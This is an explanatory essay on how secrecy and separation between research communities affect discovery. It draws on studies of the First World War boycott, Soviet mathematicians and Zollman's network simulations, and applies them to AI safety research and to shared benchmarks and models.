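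Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, but opposes slowing the research. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried to break it and failed. If American researchers stop trying, rivals may find the same weaknesses first. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest in the field. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that other experts and large technology companies also told the government that controls on research would harm national security.

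Two companies made such discoveries separately, which supports her argument that nobody can keep mathematics inside one laboratory. But both companies have some of the strongest models in the world. A rival with weaker models might need another year, and much of the internet could switch to safer cryptography in that time. So withholding the methods is worthwhile even if someone else will eventually discover them.

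The case for pausing the research is weaker. A pause would leave less new material for spies to steal, but it would also delay the discovery of other weaknesses that defenders need to know about. A pause makes sense mainly if theft is much more likely than independent discovery. The public has no good way to compare the two, because the companies have not revealed how difficult the work was. Protecting the findings better would reduce the danger of theft without stopping the research, though no company can guarantee its security.

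Secrecy also has risks. Knodel argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, but also describes how rumours spread for ten days and made the threat to encryption seem far worse than it was. If a rule gave the NSA the first look, the agency could have a reason to delay a warning, because it also breaks codes and could use the weakness against foreign targets in the meantime. People in other countries use much of the same cryptography, and they would remain exposed until someone told them about the flaw or they found it themselves.

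## What separation does to discovery

Secrecy and travel bans can protect sensitive findings, but they also change what researchers discover. Scientists who lose contact with good work elsewhere tend to produce less. But separate groups are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. AI safety researchers may not get much of this advantage, because many of them test the same models in the same ways.

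### Science after 1914

The First World War split scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of Central scientists that lasted until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses this sudden split to estimate how much the loss of contact harmed research.

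The stamps that Harvard's librarians put on incoming journals provide one measure of how much the First World War disrupted scientific communication. Before the war, a German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days. The British journal Nature went from 10 days to 27. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

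In 160 leading journals, the share of citations going to the other camp's recent research also fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share going to research from the citing author's own country. Iaria and colleagues describe this as a decline of about 85 percent, but citations to the other camp fell by less than that, because part of the change was a rise in citations to home research. On the same measure, citations to the top 1 percent of the other camp's research fell by 131 percent, which is possible only because the measure is relative to home citations.

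Scientists probably cited less of the enemy's newer work because they had not seen it, rather than because they refused to cite it. Citations to the enemy's prewar research did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists were still willing to cite the enemy.

To find out whether scientists also discovered less, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had depended on the other camp with fields that had not. Before the war, 32 percent of American biochemists' citations to leading research went to the Central camp, compared with 6 percent for American biologists. The results imply that the biochemists' output fell by about a third relative to the biologists' after 1914. Scientists who had relied on the other camp's best work also produced less research worthy of a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific words that later appeared in patents.

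Comparing fields within one country removes much of the effect of the war's other disruptions to research. The results also held when Iaria and colleagues accounted for war deaths and left out chemists, many of whom worked on poison gas. A remaining weakness is that scientists who relied on foreign research from their own side also seem to have lost output. Their loss was not statistically significant, but in the main analysis neither was the difference between their loss and that of scientists who relied on enemy research. The study is therefore better evidence that losing access to foreign research reduces output than that losing access to an enemy's research reduces it more.

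The quality of the lost research mattered. The estimated loss was about twice as large for reliance on the top 1 percent of research as for the top 3 percent. If AI safety research is similar, an exchange that includes most papers but omits the best ones may be much less useful than the number of shared papers suggests.

### Books and mathematicians after the Cold War

The collapse of communism in Europe, by contrast, suddenly increased contact between East and West. *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin, 2014) measures the effect using data on 800,000 translations. Translations from Western languages into the languages of Communist countries rose about fivefold, to the level usual among Western countries, while translations between Communist languages fell by two thirds.

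The translation gap with the West closed completely in the sciences but only partly in subjects such as history. This suggests that the old barriers had kept out scientific books that people wanted. However, a translation shows only that a publisher expected people to read it, and scientists who could read English did not need one.

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) examines what happened when people, as well as ideas, crossed the border. For decades, Soviet authorities had opened mathematicians' letters and required them to get permission to publish abroad. The two countries came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians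 emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

American mathematicians found Soviet work useful. The share of their citations going to it roughly tripled. Even Soviet papers from before 1990 received a share about 40 percent above the earlier trend, although translations of many Soviet journals had been available for years. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the New York Times about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he asked in America could help, but a Soviet visitor knew of a large body of work on such problems.

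Yet the Americans whose subjects overlapped most with Soviet ones published less after 1992. Borjas and Doran measured overlap by the correlation between each American's mix of subjects and the Soviet mix. They estimated that someone with a perfect match would publish 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than someone with a correlation of zero. That is about a third of the average American's 6.8 papers. Typical losses were much smaller because hardly anyone was a perfect match. Among the ten most prolific American mathematicians, the correlation ranged from about 0 to 0.6.

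The most likely reason for these losses is competition, not harm from the ideas. In four years, the number of full-time mathematicians with doctorates at American departments that train PhD students rose only from 6,008 to 6,147. The émigrés to the United States published an average of 27 papers between 1992 and 2008, so they were strong candidates for these jobs. Young Americans in Soviet-style fields became much more likely to stop publishing. Some of the competition was for journal space, since mathematicians also lost more output in countries closely tied to international journals.

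Total output hardly changed. Borjas and Doran used earlier careers to predict that the American mathematicians would publish 9,482 papers a year from 1992 to 1999. They actually published 8,875, and the émigrés added 371. The remaining shortfall was not statistically significant. A count of papers can't show whether mathematics gained, because a better theorem may have replaced a weaker one.

If many foreign researchers moved to a country where the number of safety jobs stayed fixed, some researchers already there would probably lose out, even if the field as a whole learned more. But a Chinese paper or open-weight model can help an American researcher without competing for that researcher's job, so such losses are a poor argument against sharing safety knowledge.

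### The same discovery twice

Separated researchers sometimes solve the same problem without knowing it. In 1971 Stephen Cook, at the University of Toronto, proved a central theorem of computer science. Leonid Levin, working in Moscow, published essentially the same result in 1973. Computer scientists now call it the Cook–Levin theorem.

The theorem is about problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, such as fitting hundreds of exams into a timetable without clashes. One of these is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable makes a logical formula true. For example, "*x* or *y*, but not both" is true when *x* is true and *y* is false. A mathematician can translate the simple steps of any procedure for checking a solution into one long formula, which can be made true exactly when some solution passes the check.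 A fast method for satisfiability would therefore give a fast method for every problem of this kind.

The duplication wasted some effort, since two exceptional mathematicians did work that one could have done. But their versions differed. Cook was interested in automated theorem proving and wrote about yes-or-no questions. Levin came from a Soviet tradition of research on brute-force search and wrote about finding solutions. His two-page paper also described a general search procedure that is slower than the best possible one by at most a constant factor, although that constant can be enormous.

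Anyone can check a proof, so the second discovery did little to make the theorem more certain. It was better evidence that the idea was important, because two research traditions had reached it from different starting points.

For measurements, a second discovery also helps show that the result is true. In January 1962 NASA announced that its Explorer XII satellite had found a new radiation belt around the Earth. Soviet rockets had already detected the same belt in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports had appeared in 1960 and 1961. The Americans could have saved some effort by reading them, but the two countries had used different instruments, so a faulty instrument was unlikely to explain both results. Glasgow's confirmation of the Moscow sapphire measurement was less independent, because the Glasgow team had learned the technique from a Moscow physicist.

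### Why less contact can help

Researchers who share every result can also all give up on a good idea at once. Zollman's (2007) *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* illustrates this with four medical researchers and a new treatment. They already understand the old treatment well, so they can learn only by trying the new one. At first only two of them think the new treatment is probably better, so only those two test it.

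The new treatment really is better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it. Each of these results had a 40 percent chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60 percent chance if it is worse. The table gives each researcher's estimate of the chance that the new treatment is better:

| Researcher | Before the tests | After seeing only their own result | After seeing both results |
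|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 41% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 56% | 46% |

If everyone shares results, all four estimates fall below 50 percent. Nobody tries the new treatment again, so nobody discovers the mistake. If D doesn't hear about C's result, D keeps testing and may still discover that the treatment works. The chance that both tests go wrong in this way is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent.

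Zollman then simulated larger groups in which the new method was always the better one:

1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better.
2. Each uses whichever method seems better at the time.
3. Each sees their own results and those of their neighbours in a network, and updates their belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.
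4. The group repeats this until everyone has returned to the old method or everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure of the new one.

He compared three networks, running each simulation 10,000 times. In a cycle, the researchers form a ring and see only the results of the two people beside them. A wheel adds links from one of these researchers to everyone else. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. The cycle was the most likely to reach the right answer and the complete network the least likely, but the complete network was much faster.

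Zollman also tested every possible network of up to six people. The share of possible links that existed predicted success better than any other common measure of network shape. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would have split the group in two.

Sparse networks are reliable but slow because each result reaches only a few people. If a run of bad luck makes the better method look worse, someone who hasn't seen those results is likely to keep testing it, but evidence in its favor also spreads slowly.

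The result also depends on one mistake being easier to correct than the other. People who continue with a bad new method keep collecting evidence against it and eventually find out, while people who wrongly return to the old method stop collecting evidence about the new one. In many real fields, a group can return to an abandoned method years later, so the second mistake is less permanent than in the simulation.

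### Where the advantage disappears

In Zollman's simulations, the old method succeeds 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated them with a wider range of settings. They raised the new method's success rate to as much as 70 percent, and varied the number of researchers and the number of trials in each round. Less contact improved the group's chances only when three conditions held together:

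- there were few researchers
- each collected little data at a time
- the two methods were almost equally good

In easier cases, less contact only slowed the group down.

The gap between the methods matters so much because it affects how often results are misleading. A method that succeeds 50.1 percent of the time will produce fewer than 500 successes in about 46 percent of 1,000-trial batches, so misleading results are almost as common as accurate ones. For a method that succeeds 60 percent of the time, the chance of fewer than 500 successes is less than one in a billion, so there are almost no misleading results and limiting their spread has no benefit.

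Some AI safety research probably falls within the narrow range where separation could help, since studies with human participants may be small and expensive, and only a handful of groups may study a particular question. But researchers can often run automated tests of a model thousands of times at little cost. In those cases, larger experiments protect against bad luck without cutting anyone off from useful results.

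Researchers can also keep pursuing several approaches without being separated. Zollman later found that groups whose members start with very strong beliefs get a similar benefit, because poor results take longer to change their minds. A funder could perhaps do the same by paying one group to keep testing a method that others have abandoned, while everyone continues to share results.

Other models give no general reason to prefer isolation. In *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (Zollman, 2012), more contact only sometimes helps a group both to agree and to find the truth. A later survey, Zollman (2025), concludes that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe. Angere and Olsson (2016) point out that groups that split a large question into parts must eventually combine their results to answer the whole question.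 Whether an AI system is safe is often a question of this kind, since one group may understand how the model works and another how people use it.

### Twenty trials, together or apart

A smaller example shows the possible benefit of isolation separately from its drawbacks. Suppose a safety method succeeds 60 percent of the time, and a community drops it if fewer than half of its trials succeed. Two communities can run 20 trials between them. They can pool the results and make one decision, or run 10 trials each and decide separately.

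Pooling gives a 12.8 percent chance that fewer than 10 trials succeed and both communities drop the method. With only 10 trials, a single community has a 16.6 percent chance of seeing fewer than five successes. If the results are independent, the chance that both communities drop the method is 0.166 × 0.166, or 2.8 percent. The chance that at least one does is much higher:

| | Pooled: 20 trials | Separate: 10 trials each |
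|---|---|---|
| Both drop a good method (60% success) | 12.8% | 2.8% |
| At least one drops it | 12.8% | 30.5% |
| At least one keeps a bad method (40% success) | 24.5% | 59.9% |

Separation makes the good method much more likely to survive in at least one community, but each community is more likely to lose it than if they had pooled their trials. Separation also makes a bad method more likely to survive somewhere, which is serious if a company relies on that method to prevent harm.

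The communities can recover the gain only by comparing results later. The chance that exactly one of them drops the good method is 27.7 percent. If the other runs 100 more trials with it, the chance that fewer than half succeed is only 1.7 percent, so that community will almost certainly have strong evidence to show the one that gave up. Without later contact, the community that gave up could go without a useful method indefinitely.

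The community that kept the method also needs time to collect more evidence before the other community's unlucky results lead it to stop. If the two combined their results right after their first 10 trials each and applied the same rule to the total, the chance of losing the method everywhere would go back to 12.8 percent.

### Whether AI safety communities are independent

Zollman's simulations and the 2.8 percent figure both assume that one group's bad luck is independent of another's. Two groups can violate this assumption even if they have never spoken. Suppose both communities test the method on the same copy of an open-weight model, using the same 10 questions and settings that always produce the same answers. They will get identical results, so both will drop the method 16.6 percent of the time, which is worse than if they had pooled 20 different trials.

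Even a small chance of a shared flaw removes much of the advantage. Suppose a benchmark has a 10 percent chance of containing a mistake that makes the good method look like a failure. If both communities use that benchmark, the chance that both drop the method rises from 2.8 to 12.5 percent. If they use different benchmarks, each with an independent 10 percent chance of such a mistake, it rises to 6.2 percent.

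American and Chinese researchers use many of the same models and tests. The Peking University team, for example, built Safe RLHF on an American model. Sharing them spreads useful methods, but it also means that American and Chinese results can agree because both contain the same error. If researchers in the two countries stopped talking but kept using the same models and tests, they would lose the benefits of contact, and their results would still not be independent.

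Researchers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and two groups that choose different graders may still overlook the same failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

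AI safety and AI ethics researchers often use different kinds of evidence, which makes their findings more independent. If an automated test and a study of people affected by a system both found that a safeguard worked, their agreement would be more convincing than agreement between two automated tests. This is one reason to keep some distance between the fields, but the distance helps only if both fields examine the same claim, which they seldom do.

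Companies test their own unreleased models, often with tests that nobody outside the company has seen, so their evidence may be fairly independent. But they keep much of it secret. If one company abandoned a method for detecting deception after a few unlucky tests and a competitor later found that it worked well, the first company might never find out.
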